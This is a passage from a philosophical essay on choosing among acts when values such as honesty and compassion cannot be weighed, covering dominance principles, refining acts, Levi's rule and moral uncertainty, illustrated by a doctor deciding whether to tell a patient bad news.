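Averages are more convincing when the same choice comes up many times. If Mira plays the Hard Game twice, she has a 50% chance of one head and one tail, which leaves her with (2, 2), a clear improvement. Her chance of having gained both marbles and matchsticks is about 66% after ten rounds and about 99.9% after a hundred. Negative Dominance therefore permits her to prefer a series of games, but not a single game.

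The doctor can't rely on this to the same extent. Mira's marbles all go to Mira, but a doctor who leaves the news to relatives a hundred times will have about fifty patients who were told bluntly and fifty who were falsely reassured. The average over all of them may be better on both values than silence, but each patient gets only one of the two outcomes.

### Some prize wins under every weighting

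Let w be the weight on marbles and 1 − w the weight on matchsticks. The overall scores in the Hard Game are then:

- (4, −2) scores 4(1 − w) − 2w, or 4 − 6w, which is above zero if w is less than 2/3.
- (−2, 4) scores −2(1 − w) + 4w, or 6w − 2, which is above zero if w is more than 1/3.
- The game scores the average of the two, which is 1 for every w.

Keeping what she has scores zero. The two prizes' average score is positive whatever w is, so "best under every admissible weighting" favours the game. It also follows that at least one prize beats keeping what she has under any given weighting, and both do if w is between 1/3 and 2/3. But neither prize beats it under every weighting, so if all weights between 0 and 1 are admissible, Negative Dominance rules out the verdict that the game is better.

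Tarsney and colleagues propose a weaker principle that fits the first verdict. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The winning outcome may differ between completions. They suggest that Negative Dominance seems compelling because people confuse it with this weaker principle.

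The strength of this argument depends on why the agent has no weights. Suppose a doctor has none only because she hasn't had time to work out the right w. She still knows that leaving the news to the sister beats silence whatever w turns out to be, because leaving it to the sister scores 5 + 2w and silence scores 3 + 3w, a difference of 2 − w. It would be odd for her to stay silent just because the winning outcome is unknown. If "better overall" is vague, the same reasoning applies to every acceptable way of making it precise.

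It has much less force for a doctor who thinks it wrong to trade honesty for comfort at any exchange rate. If the doctor leaves the news to the sister, there is an even chance that the patient will be comforted by a falsehood. The average hides this trade, and a higher honesty score in the other outcome doesn't undo it. Such a doctor can accept an act that is certain to be at least as honest and as compassionate as its rivals, but may not accept one that is so only on average.

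The arithmetic also relies on the simplification that the two values trade off at a constant rate. Suppose a doctor thinks that honesty is worth little without compassion, and compassion little without honesty, and so multiplies the two scores. An act that is certain to score (5, 5) is worth 25. An act with an even chance of scoring (9, 2) or (2, 9) averages (5.5, 5.5), which is higher on both values, but either outcome is worth only 18. If this doctor chose by the average scores, the outcome would certainly be worse.

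This doctor still values each dimension evenly, since an extra point of honesty always adds the same amount for a given level of compassion. Mira can't multiply her scores, because she always wants more of both, however much she has lost, and multiplying would make an extra marble bad whenever her matchstick score was negative. A scale from 0 to 10 has no negative scores, so multiplying is coherent there. The doctor who multiplies and the doctor who adds agree that an act with higher scores on both values is better when outcomes are certain, but they can disagree when outcomes are uncertain.

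### How a finer description can bring the dilemma back

Now suppose that Mira, rather than a coin, decides which prize she gets. "Make a trade" is a coarse act that she could carry out in two ways, and if she is equally likely to do either, it scores (1, 1). That beats keeping what she has on both dimensions, so by London and Mohseni's test, she should trade.

If Mira refines the act, its variants are (4, −2) and (−2, 4). The original act beat its only rival, (0, 0), on both dimensions, but neither variant does. Neither variant beats the other on both dimensions either, so Mira now has three options and no way to rank them. The refinement is still permissible because the variants average (1, 1), as the Refinement Reflection Principle requires. Spreading scores apart can produce a variant that wins on every value, which is the possibility behind London and Mohseni's dilemma theorem, but it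 can also split an act that already wins on every value into variants that don't.

An agent who knew w would still gain from refining, as with the split of telling into (10, 3) and (6, 5). At w = 0.2, for example, the best available score rises from 1 to 2.8.

Without weighting the values, Mira could toss a coin to choose between the trades, which would recreate the Hard Game. If Expectationalism is right, the coin toss beats keeping what she has, so she can rule out doing nothing. But the toss doesn't beat either trade on both dimensions, so her choice among the remaining options is still open. If Negative Dominance is right, she had no good reason to prefer "make a trade", and the coarse description hid the dilemma.

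Levi's theory gives a different reason against doing nothing. It permits an option only if the option is best under at least one of the agent's ways of weighting her values. Keeping what she has passes this test when Mira is offered either trade alone, but fails when she is offered both, because under every weighting at least one of the trades is better. Lederman finds this implausible, because if Mira may keep what she has when offered each trade separately, it is hard to see why she may not when offered both.

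The doctor has some control over the sister and could ask her to be plain (9, 4) or reassuring (1, 10). Choosing what to ask for brings back the conflict between honesty and compassion. Handing the matter over without instructions seemed to avoid that conflict only because it left the decision to the sister. This creates a bad incentive, since a doctor who wants an act that wins on every value can sometimes get one by not asking how it will be carried out.

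With further thought, the sister may again find a better option. She could say that the results are serious and that the doctor will come tomorrow to explain them. This might score (7, 8), which beats silence on both values without averaging bluntness and false comfort. More detail can bring a dilemma back or remove it, so neither finding a winning act nor failing to find one is final.

### Looking at the outcomes

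Before choosing the winning act, the doctor should list its main possible outcomes, with a rough probability and a score on each value for each outcome. If every outcome is at least as good as the rival on both values, the act doesn't win only on average. If some outcomes are better on both and others are mixed, as with telling in private, preferring the act satisfies Negative Dominance, but the doctor still accepts a risk on one value. If no outcome is better on both, the doctor is playing the Hard Game.

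A quick calculation can sometimes rule out the last case. Withholding scores 6 for compassion and the scale stops at 10, so an act that averages 7 must have at least a 1/4 chance of scoring above 6. An act that averages 9 for honesty must have at least a 6/7 chance of beating withholding's 3. These minimum chances add up to about 1.11, so telling in private has at least a 10% chance of being better on both values, whatever its outcomes are. For leaving the news to the sister, the minimum chances are 1/4 and 2/7. They add up to only 0.54, so the two need not overlap, and the doctor has to look at the outcomes.

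The calculation treats the score for withholding as certain, but withholding can also turn out in several ways. The patient might stay calm all week, or she might guess the truth from a nurse's face and feel betrayed. The doctor should list the outcomes of both acts and compare the whole lists. Comparing the outcomes state by state would repeat the mistake Rabinowicz found in Complementary Dominance.

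Sometimes the doctor can shorten a mixed list of outcomes by deciding exactly how to carry out the act, or by phoning the sister to ask what she plans to say. If neither is possible, the doctor has to decide whether a better average is reason enough to act, and should be more reluctant to accept that it is if the patient is lied to in one of the outcomes.

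## How this differs from finding the weights, and what moral uncertainty adds

A doctor who knew how honesty and compassion trade off would not need an act that is best on both. If w is the weight on compassion, telling scores 8 − 4w and withholding scores 3 + 3w, so the doctor would only have to find out whether w is above or below 5/7. Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate the value of learning this.

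### What knowing the weight is worth

Suppose the doctor believes that w has a correct value and thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average is 1/2, at which telling scores 6 and withholding scores 4.5, so a doctor who learns nothing more should tell. Learning w would change this decision only if w turned out to be above 5/7. Withholding would then be better by 7w − 5 points, which rises steadily from 0 at w = 5/7 to 2 at w = 1 and so averages 1. The chance that w is above 5/7 is 2/7, so learning w would raise the expected score by 2/7 of a point.

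On the same assumptions, describing the act more finely can be worth much more than learning w. If the doctor splits telling into (9, 7) and (7, 1), the better variant scores 8 at the average weight, a gain of two points, and learning w is worth nothing. But a finer description can also make learning w more valuable. If the variants are (10, 3) and (6, 5), the gain is only half a point, and the value of learning w rises from 2/7 (about 0.29) to 11/24 (about 0.46). The doctor's best choice without knowing w is now (10, 3), which does badly if w is high, so a mistake about w loses more points.

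MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply the same reasoning to a student called Sophie. She could work for a charity and save 100 strangers' lives, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, where each improvement is worth 0.3 of a life saved. She is 95% confident in a partial view, on which benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident in an impartial view, on which they matter equally. If saving a stranger is worth 1 unit on the partial view, becoming a lawyer is worth 660 units on either view. The charity job is worth 100 units on the partial view and 10,000 on the impartial one, so its expected value is 595 and she should become a lawyer. But learning which view is true has a 5% chance of gaining her 9,340 units, so it is worth 467 units, or about 28 years of a forty-year career as a lawyer. If her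 studies had to come out of that career, she should be willing to spend just over sixteen years on ethics, provided that they gave her the answer for certain.

Few people expect certainty from studying ethics, and its value drops quickly as its conclusions become less reliable. In another of their examples, a foundation has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens, and its leader is 99% confident that the hens' conditions don't matter. Learning the truth for certain would be worth $3.7 million. If philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the grant. Likewise, the doctor's 2/7 of a point is the most that thinking about w could be worth, and an hour of unaided reflection is probably worth much less.

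All of this assumes that there is a correct weight to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the view that options seem incommensurable only because we know too little with Derek Parfit's view that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". A doctor who agrees with Parfit will reject the calculation because it assigns a value to a discovery that nobody can make. The doctor will also object to the first step, which averaged over w to get a weight of 1/2, because there was no more reason to treat the values as equally important than to pick any other weight.

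### Changing the scale

Treating every weight as equally likely makes the choice depend on the scoring scale, even for someone who believes in a correct weight. Marking compassion out of 100 instead of 10 lowers the threshold, so at a weight of 1/2, telling now scores 24 and withholding 31.5. The doctor claimed to know nothing about w both times, but should tell on one scale and withhold on the other. The doctor could avoid this by converting the probabilities along with the scores, but that requires an opinion about which weights are likely on a particular scale.

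Dominance doesn't have this problem. If telling in private scores (9, 7) and withholding scores (3, 6), marking compassion out of 100 changes the scores to (9, 70) and (3, 60), but telling is still better on both values. The doctor could also square the scores or replace them with ranks without changing the result, because testing for dominance only requires ranking the acts on each value.

Acts whose scores are averages over uncertain outcomes are an exception. Leaving the news to the sister has an even chance of scoring 9 or 1 for honesty, which averages 5 and beats the 3 for saying nothing. But if the step from 1 to 3 matters as much as the step from 3 to 9, an even chance of 9 or 1 is no better than a certain 3, and the two acts tie on honesty. Changing a scale's unit or zero point doesn't affect which average is higher, but other changes that keep the scores in order can.

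### Levi's rule

Levi's theory doesn't require the doctor to find a single weight before acting. An agent's commitments leave open a set of ways to evaluate the options, which Levi (1986) calls permissible in *Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of *Hard Choices*. An option is *V-admissible* if it ranks best under at least one permissible evaluation. For Levi, a rational agent chooses among the V-admissible options, and its choice need not be optimal. London and Mohseni explain that the agent considers every weighted mixture of its values and can turn to second-order values if several acts remain. They add that someone who chooses this way may not behave as if maximizing any single utility function.

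If the doctor has not ruled out any weights, Levi's rule permits both telling and withholding, since each is best under some weights. The test for dominance picks neither. If the doctor rules out every weight above 5/7, Levi's rule permits only telling. Levi's rule always permits at least one act, while the test for dominance may pick none. But Levi's rule often permits more than one of the acts the doctor was trying to choose between.

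Levi's rule can also exclude acts that no other act dominates. Suppose the doctor could hint that the illness is serious without saying how serious, and that this hint scores (5, 5). Neither telling, at (8, 4), nor withholding, at (3, 6), is better than the hint on both values. But the hint scores 5 at every weight, while the better of the other two acts always scores at least 5.14, so the hint is never best and Levi's rule excludes it.

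One might defend this on the grounds that the doctor could do better with a lottery. A 45% chance of telling and a 55% chance of withholding averages (5.25, 5.1), which is better than the hint on both values. But neither telling nor withholding is itself better than the hint on both values, so a doctor who refuses to play Lederman's Hard Game will reject this defence and has some reason to keep the hint on the list.

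### Narrowing the weights instead of finding them

A doctor who can't name w may still be sure about some easy trade-offs. Suppose the doctor judges that four points of compassion are worth more than one point of honesty, which means that w is above 0.2. The doctor also judges that three points of honesty are worth more than two of compassion, which means that w is below 0.6. The three acts from the unhelpful split then score as follows at the two ends of the range:

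| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell, first variant (10, 3) | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Tell, second variant (6, 5) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Withhold (3, 6) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

No act dominates the others, but (10, 3) scores highest at both ends. Each score changes at a constant rate as w changes, so (10, 3) also scores highest everywhere in between. The doctor can choose it without deciding whether w is 0.3 or 0.5. With more than two values, the same reasoning applies, but the doctor has to check every corner of the permitted region.

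The two methods work together here. Before the split, the doctor already knew enough about w to prefer telling to withholding, but had only the coarse act at (8, 4). Describing the acts more finely added the option at (10, 3), and the rough limits on w are enough to show that it is better than the coarse act, by between 0.2 and 1.4 points depending on w.

Dominance is the extreme case in which the doctor has ruled out no weights, so an act has to be best at both w = 0 and w = 1. Finding the exact weight is the opposite extreme. Most people who face such a choice are probably somewhere in between, and it would be wasteful to insist on dominance when a few confident judgements about the weight would settle the choice.

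However, the limits that narrowing puts on w depend on the scale. If the doctor marked compassion out of 100, the range from 0.2 to 0.6 would become roughly 0.02 to 0.13. The method also won't suit every doctor who lacks weights. Someone who has run out of time, or who thinks that several weightings are equally good, can still reject the extreme ones. A doctor who thinks it wrong to trade honesty for comfort can't, because judging that "three points of honesty are worth more than two of compassion" already means trading one against the other.

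### When the dimensions are moral theories

So far, the doctor has been sure that honesty and compassion both matter. Another doctor might be unsure which moral theory is true, with 60% confidence in a rights theory, on which patients are entitled to the truth, and 40% in a welfare theory, on which only suffering and happiness matter. Telling the patient the truth scores 8 on the rights theory and 4 on the welfare theory, while withholding it scores 3 and 6. These illustrative numbers are the same as before, but the columns now represent two theories that can't both be true.

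MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to a theory, the option's *choiceworthiness*. They argue that people should treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, and so choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. This is the sum of the option's scores under each theory, each multiplied by one's credence, or degree of confidence, that the theory is true. Telling then scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4, or 6.4, and withholding scores 4.2.

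MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Susan to argue against simply following the theory that seems most likely to be true. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would either save Anne, but at half her normal welfare, or cure Charlotte completely. Splitting it equally would save both at slightly under half their normal welfare. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully or not at all.

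| | Only Anne's welfare counts | Both count | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose is not the best option on either theory, so Susan would never do it if she followed her favourite theory. Yet it seems the obvious choice, because it is nearly as good as the best option whether or not chimpanzees count. With these numbers, splitting has the highest expected score if her credence that Charlotte counts is between about 2% and 96%. Dominance doesn't settle Susan's choice, since no option is best on both theories. Levi's rule would forbid splitting if only the two theories were permissible, but allows it if mixtures of them are permissible too.

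### Comparing what is at stake on different theories

Susan's two theories give Anne's welfare the same importance, which puts their scores on the same scale. The doctor's theories have no such point in common, so their scores can't be compared this way. If the welfare theory's scores were ten times as large, telling would have an expected score of 20.8 and withholding 25.8, so the doctor should withhold. But the welfare theory would still rank every act and every gamble exactly as before.

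The main difficulty for expected choiceworthiness is that neither theory determines how many of its units equal one of the other's. Numbers can represent a theory's ranking of acts and gambles, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Credences can settle how much each theory counts, which is part of what a weight does, but they don't convert one scale into the other.

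MacAskill and colleagues think that many comparisons of value between moral theories are obvious, though some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are impossible. If one theory counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures, and they agree about every case that involves only humans, it is natural to say that they value a human life equally. It also seems to make sense to say that someone once saw theft from large companies as a minor wrong and now finds it outrageous, which compares the person's earlier moral view with their current one.

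Scaling the theories so that the gap between the best and the worst option is the same on each can distort their values, as MacAskill and colleagues show. They imagine a world with 100 humans and 800 animals, where each animal life is worth half a human one on the theory that counts animals. On the natural comparison, the humans are worth 100 on both theories, and the animals add 400 on the theory that counts them. Equalizing the gaps cuts the humans' value on that theory from 100 to 20. Someone who came to care about animals would then have to think humans less valuable than before, which is hard to believe.

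Points of agreement don't always settle the scale either. Suppose ordinary morality holds that killing someone is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, and a rival theory holds that the two are equally bad. If the theories agree about how bad killing is, then letting someone die is 1,000 times as bad on the rival theory as on ordinary morality. If they agree about letting someone die, then killing is only a thousandth as bad on the rival theory. MacAskill and colleagues use this example to show that verdicts under moral uncertainty can depend on which comparison one makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that looking for common ground offers little help with theories as different as utilitarianism and Kantianism.

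### Dominance across theories

Some choices don't require a common scale. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, in which case either dish is fine, but she also takes seriously the view that it has value, in which case the risotto is better. MacAskill and colleagues think it is clear that Jane should choose the risotto. They endorse a principle of dominance, on which one option is more appropriate than another if it is more choiceworthy on some of the theories a person gives credence to and equally choiceworthy on all the others. By "more appropriate" they mean that a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it.

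The principle compares options only within each theory. Jane doesn't need to know how bad foie gras is on one theory compared with anything on the other, or how likely either theory is. The principle also works for theories that only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

The doctor can therefore use finer description as before. Telling the patient in private might score 9 on the rights theory, because it respects her claim to the truth, and 7 on the welfare theory, because it lets her family prepare. If withholding the truth scores 3 and 6, the doctor should tell her in private. Multiplying either theory's scores by any positive number doesn't change this. This is the strongest reason to look for a dominating act under moral uncertainty, since it is harder to convert between rival theories than between two values the doctor already accepts.

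### A veto for every theory

Any theory can block dominance, even one we think very unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. Neither option dominates, because lying is better according to utilitarianism but worse according to the other theory. A rule of choosing only dominating acts would therefore give Doug no answer, although it seems obvious that he should lie.

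Expected choiceworthiness can do even worse here. If the absolutist theory makes lying infinitely wrong, then a credence of 1%, or of one in a billion, is enough to outweigh the ten lives. Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation can no longer rank the two options. MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. They mainly reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since there is some tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They add that absolutism may only rank acts, without making any of them infinitely bad. Alternatively, the two theories might agree about how bad a lie is, but lives might be infinitely less important on absolutism. In their numerical example, Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism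 on this second scale is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

Keeping dominance but ignoring theories with very low credence makes the answer depend on how finely one divides up the theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people. She is unsure of the exact formula for prioritarianism, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. If she ignored every theory below 1.5%, only utilitarianism would be left. MacAskill and colleagues use the case to argue against following one's favourite theory, but it counts just as much against a cut-off.

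A better response is to treat dominance as enough to make an option more appropriate than its rivals, but not as a requirement for choosing it. If a single theory ranks the option below a rival, the dominance principle doesn't apply. That doesn't make the theory right, and the person can turn to other considerations.

Dominance makes no use of credences, but they can help even without an exact comparison between theories. On the original scores, telling is five points better on the rights theory, and withholding is two points better on the welfare theory. At 60% credence in the rights theory, telling has the higher expected score unless a point on the welfare theory is worth more than 3.75 points on the rights theory. At 90% credence the limit is 22.5, and at 99% it is about 250. A doctor can tell the patient if she is sure only that the exchange rate is below the limit for her credence.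 This is the same method as narrowing w, except that credences are used for part of the narrowing.

### One theory that can't compare the options

A theory can also block dominance without favouring the other option. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who has 99.99% confidence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a theory on which wellbeing can't be compared between people. They can either save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. Saving the lives doesn't dominate, because the two options are incomparable on the second theory, so saving the lives isn't at least as good on every theory.

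Checking every consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons doesn't help by itself. One of them scores the headache at a trillion and the hundred lives at 1, and even 0.01% of a trillion is far more than the million points that utilitarianism assigns to saving the lives. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the filled-in scores don't have to be on the same scale as utilitarianism's. They rescale each theory's scores so that both sets have the same variance. The biggest disagreement is then about the same size on each theory, so the 99.99% credence in utilitarianism favours saving the hundred lives.

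This gives the right answer, but it brings back the common scale that dominance avoided. If only one theory has gaps, the person could more simply prefer one act to another when no theory ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. A theory that can't compare the acts doesn't block the preference. A rule of this kind, applied to several people's lives, led to the circle that Hedden and Muñoz found with professors and journalists, but it can't lead to one when only one theory has gaps. In a circle, every complete theory would have to rank each act at least as high as the next, and so rank them all equally. The gappy theory would then have to rank each act above the next, which no consistent theory can do all the way around a circle.

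The rule still has problems. It can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A against C, if the theory with gaps ranks C above A and can't compare either with B. Once two theories have gaps, the rule can also rank four acts in a circle. So it can handle one eccentric theory, but not widespread incomparability.

### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Some philosophers think the exercise is misguided, because what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true and not on which theories they find likely. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) contrasts two cooks. Carla is about to sweeten a cake with syrup from a bottle that might contain arsenic. Martha wants a steak and has concluded, after careful study, that eating meat is permissible, though she isn't certain. Carla would do wrong to use the syrup even if it turns out to be harmless. But Weatherson thinks that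 if Martha is right about meat, she does nothing wrong by eating the steak, even though tofu would have been morally safe.

Part of the argument concerns the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other is definitely permissible. This might seem to explain why Martha should order the tofu. But suppose she is sure of the principle, sure that tofu is permissible, and almost sure that steak is too. She can then work out that steak is wrong, so she can't be almost sure that it is permissible. The principle would make it incoherent to be uncertain about meat, which Weatherson finds absurd.

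The usual reply is that "wrong" and "ought" have more than one sense. When Susan splits the drug, she knows this isn't the best act on either theory, but it may still be what she ought to do given her uncertainty. On this reply, Martha is unsure whether eating steak is wrong, and the principle implies only that ordering it would be reckless or irrational. Weatherson considers a version of the principle in these terms and doubts that "irrational" is the right criticism of Martha either.

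Weatherson also objects that someone who gives up steak only because eating it might be wrong cares about wrongness as such instead of about animals. He regards this as a kind of moral fetishism. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both. They also note that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or amount to free riding. A doctor who worries that silence might be dishonest seems to have a motive Weatherson would accept.

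In *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues that if people's moral beliefs affected what they ought to do, then being convinced of a false moral view would excuse them from blame, and Harman thinks that it doesn't. Andrew Sepielli replies in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* by using the probabilities that the evidence supports instead of the person's own confidence. A person who ignored good evidence against a cruel doctrine would then have no excuse.

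Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, expects the search for a theory of choice under moral uncertainty to fail, partly because there is no way to compare stakes between theories. Dominance doesn't compare stakes, so this reason doesn't count against it. Hedden's other reason is that people can in principle work out moral truths, so ignorance of them arguably doesn't excuse anyone. If sound, this reason does count against dominance. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that the difference between moral and factual uncertainty is only apparent, and comes from features of the cases philosophers have compared.

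The dispute matters less when one act dominates. If the doctor knows the facts, and the true theory is among those the doctor takes seriously, then it ranks telling in private strictly above withholding whenever all of those theories do. Weatherson and Harman could then recommend the same act as MacAskill and colleagues. The two sides would disagree in a case like Jane's, where the true theory may rank neither dish above the other.

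The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Abelard Podgorski that if we ignore our moral beliefs when the facts are uncertain too, we should sometimes choose an act that we are certain is worse than another. Suppose a wise colleague assures the doctor that telling the patient today is better than waiting, but doesn't say why. The doctor concludes that either the rights theory is true and the patient wants to know now, or the welfare theory is true and she would rather wait. The doctor finds these equally likely, and telling today is one point better in both cases. Suppose also that the rights theory is true, and that on this theory waiting would be five points better for a patient who would rather wait. Judged by the true theory and the doctor's beliefs about the patient, waiting is better by an average of two points, even though the doctor is certain that telling today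 is better. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who says that only the moral truth matters, although it depends on a rather unusual link between moral and factual beliefs.

### The doctor who is sure that both values count

A doctor who is a pluralist about value thinks that honesty and compassion both matter, and is unsure only how they compare. Weatherson's and Harman's objections largely don't apply to this doctor, who isn't hedging against the chance that compassion has value. An act that is better on both values is better overall at any positive weights, and is still better if no weights are correct. So a philosopher can consistently accept dominance across values and reject every theory of choice under moral uncertainty, as Hedden appears to do.

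The pluralist doesn't face the veto in its original form either, since no value on the list has a credence of 1%. But a trivial value can block a choice just as an improbable theory can. If politeness is on the list, an act that saves a life but is slightly rude doesn't dominate letting the patient die politely. The pluralist can't dismiss politeness as improbable, but can reply that it certainly doesn't matter enough to justify letting the patient die. This limits its weight, and the doctor can then proceed as with the range from 0.2 to 0.6.

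A pluralist who relies on dominance has no credences over theories to discard, but still ignores how much better one act is than another on each value. A five-point lead on honesty counts the same as a lead of a tenth of a point. Gaps in the ranking on a single value are just as much a problem for the pluralist, as when the doctor couldn't rank the acts on compassion alone.

A pluralist and a morally uncertain doctor can also have reason to investigate different things, even when their numbers match. Suppose the pluralist knows that w is 0.4, the doctor has 40% credence in the welfare theory, and the theories share a scale. For both, telling scores 6.4 and withholding 4.2. If the doctor could learn which theory is true before acting, the best act would score 8 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. That averages 7.2, so learning the answer would raise the expected score by 0.8.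 The pluralist already knows the weight and has nothing comparable to learn, so only finding a better act would help.

The losses also differ. If the rights theory is true, the uncertain doctor who tells the patient has lost nothing of value, because what the doctor gave up matters only on the welfare theory. The pluralist who tells has given up two points of compassion that were worth having, even though telling was right. The pluralist therefore has reason to look for a way of telling that keeps them, even when they know exactly how the two values trade off.

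## When to stop, and what to do if no act wins on every value

It takes time to look for a better way to tell the patient, who is waiting. London and Mohseni's proof that refining is worthwhile assumes that it takes no time or other resources, so they add a rule for cases where it does.

Suppose every refinement has the same cost, and the expected gain falls with each refinement, approaching zero. London and Mohseni prove that the agent should keep refining as long as the next refinement's expected gain is at least its cost, and then act. If the expected gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points and each refinement costs 0.2, the first three bring net gains of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, or 1.15 in total. The fourth would lose 0.075, so the doctor should stop after three. If each refinement cost more than 1 point, the doctor should act without refining at all.

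The rule works because each refinement gains less than the one before, so once a refinement's gain doesn't exceed the loss from thinking longer, no later one's will either. The same reasoning holds if that loss rises as the day goes on, but it fails when ideas build on one another. Suppose the doctor first thinks about where to hold the conversation, which gains only 0.1, and this brings to mind inviting the patient's sister, which gains 1. If each refinement involves a loss of 0.2, the two together have a net gain of 0.7, but a doctor who looks only one step ahead would never start.

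The stopping rule also requires more knowledge than the theorem about free refinement, which requires only a chance that the variants differ. To apply the rule, a doctor has to estimate how much the next refinement will gain, and one without much experience would have to guess. The estimate should also change with what the doctor has already found, since an act that scores 9.5 out of 10 leaves at most half a point to gain.

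### When the cost falls on a different value

The rule subtracts the cost of refining from the gain, so both must be on one scale. With two values, they may not be. Suppose each round of thought is expected to make telling more honest and leave its compassion unchanged, but the patient spends the time in fear, which costs 0.2 points of compassion. If w is the weight on compassion, a round that gains g points of honesty is worthwhile only if (1 − w)g is at least 0.2w. That puts an upper limit on w:

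| Round | Gain in honesty | Cost in compassion | Worthwhile if w is no more than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

A doctor who is sure that w lies between 0.2 and 0.6 can justify the first two rounds but can't decide whether to have a third. A doctor who hasn't ruled out any weights can't justify even the first, because when w is 1, only the drawback counts. Deciding whether to refine the acts therefore requires the doctor to weigh honesty against compassion, which refining them was meant to avoid.

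While the doctor spends an hour thinking, the patient goes without the news, so thinking first is also a way of withholding it. A doctor who believes the patient is entitled to the truth has to treat that delay as part of the dilemma.

The doctor can sometimes decide whether to keep thinking without weighting the values. It may be possible to think on the way to the ward, without loss to anyone, or the gains and losses from more thought may both be in compassion. More thought can also have a net expected gain on every value, but that gain depends on what the doctor will do with the results.

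### If the doctor can't pick the better variant

Refining an act helps by letting the agent choose the better variant. An agent with a single scale can always do this, but an agent without weights often can't. Suppose telling scores (8, 4) on average because the doctor is equally likely to do it in a way that scores (10, 3) or one that scores (6, 5). Neither variant is better on both values, and if the doctor separates them and then flips a coin, the average is still (8, 4), so the patient has waited without any gain.

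A doctor in this position benefits only if the split produces a variant she can choose without weights. Suppose she would otherwise tell the patient at once. With probability p, further thought will split telling into two variants that score (9, 7) and (7, 1) for honesty and compassion, and she will choose the first. Otherwise it will produce (10, 3) and (6, 5), and she will toss a coin. Her expected scores are then 8 + p for honesty and 4 + 3p − 0.2 for compassion, where the 0.2 is the loss from waiting. Thinking for another round beats telling at once on both values if 3p is more than 0.2, so p must be above 1/15.

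This gives a stopping rule for someone without weights: keep thinking while the expected gain on each value exceeds the loss from waiting on that value. The rule compares only averages, so it can favor waiting when p is 0.1, even though the patient then waits for nothing nine times out of ten. But the possible better outcome, (9, 7) minus the loss from waiting, still beats telling at once on both values, so even a doctor who accepts Negative Dominance may prefer to keep thinking. If p is below 1/15, waiting reduces compassion on average, and she again needs a weight to compare that loss with the small chance of a more honest conversation.

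### Better, but still hard

Refinement can also clearly improve an act without settling the choice. Suppose the doctor thinks of telling the patient with her sister there, which scores (9, 5). This beats plain telling, (8, 4), on both values, so it replaces it. But withholding, at (3, 6), is still a point more compassionate, so neither remaining act wins on both values.

We should expect this from the small improvement argument, since improving one of two incommensurable acts may make no difference unless the improvement is large. Here, the weight at which the doctor should switch to withholding rises from 5/7 (about 0.71) to 6/7 (about 0.86), so a doctor whose highest admissible weight is 0.8 should now choose telling. For a doctor who has ruled out no weights, the choice remains unresolved until telling reaches 6 for compassion.

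At some point the doctor has to stop looking and do something. Philosophers disagree about what that should be.

### Picking any undominated act

The simplest advice is to do any act that no other act dominates. Sen's standard of maximization permits this, and following it never leaves anyone unable to choose. As Broome points out in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, a rational person doesn't need to believe an option is better than the others to choose it. Buridan's ass, which starved because it had no reason to prefer either pile of hay, was irrational.

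In another chapter of the volume, Herlitz objects that a series of such choices can end badly. Suppose the sister is visiting on Monday. The doctor can tell the patient with her there (9, 5) or withhold (3, 6), and withholds. On Tuesday the sister has gone home. The doctor can now tell the patient plainly (8, 4) or go on withholding, and tells. The doctor never chose a dominated act, but ended up with (8, 4) after turning down (9, 5), which is better on both values. In Herlitz's version, the agent can then pay to switch back to the better option. If the cycle could repeat, the rule would permit the agent to lose all their money.

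The doctor can usually avoid this by looking ahead. It should be clear on Monday that the sister will leave, and telling a patient can't be undone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that careers succeed only if people stay in them long enough, so the reasons for taking one up already count against constant switching.

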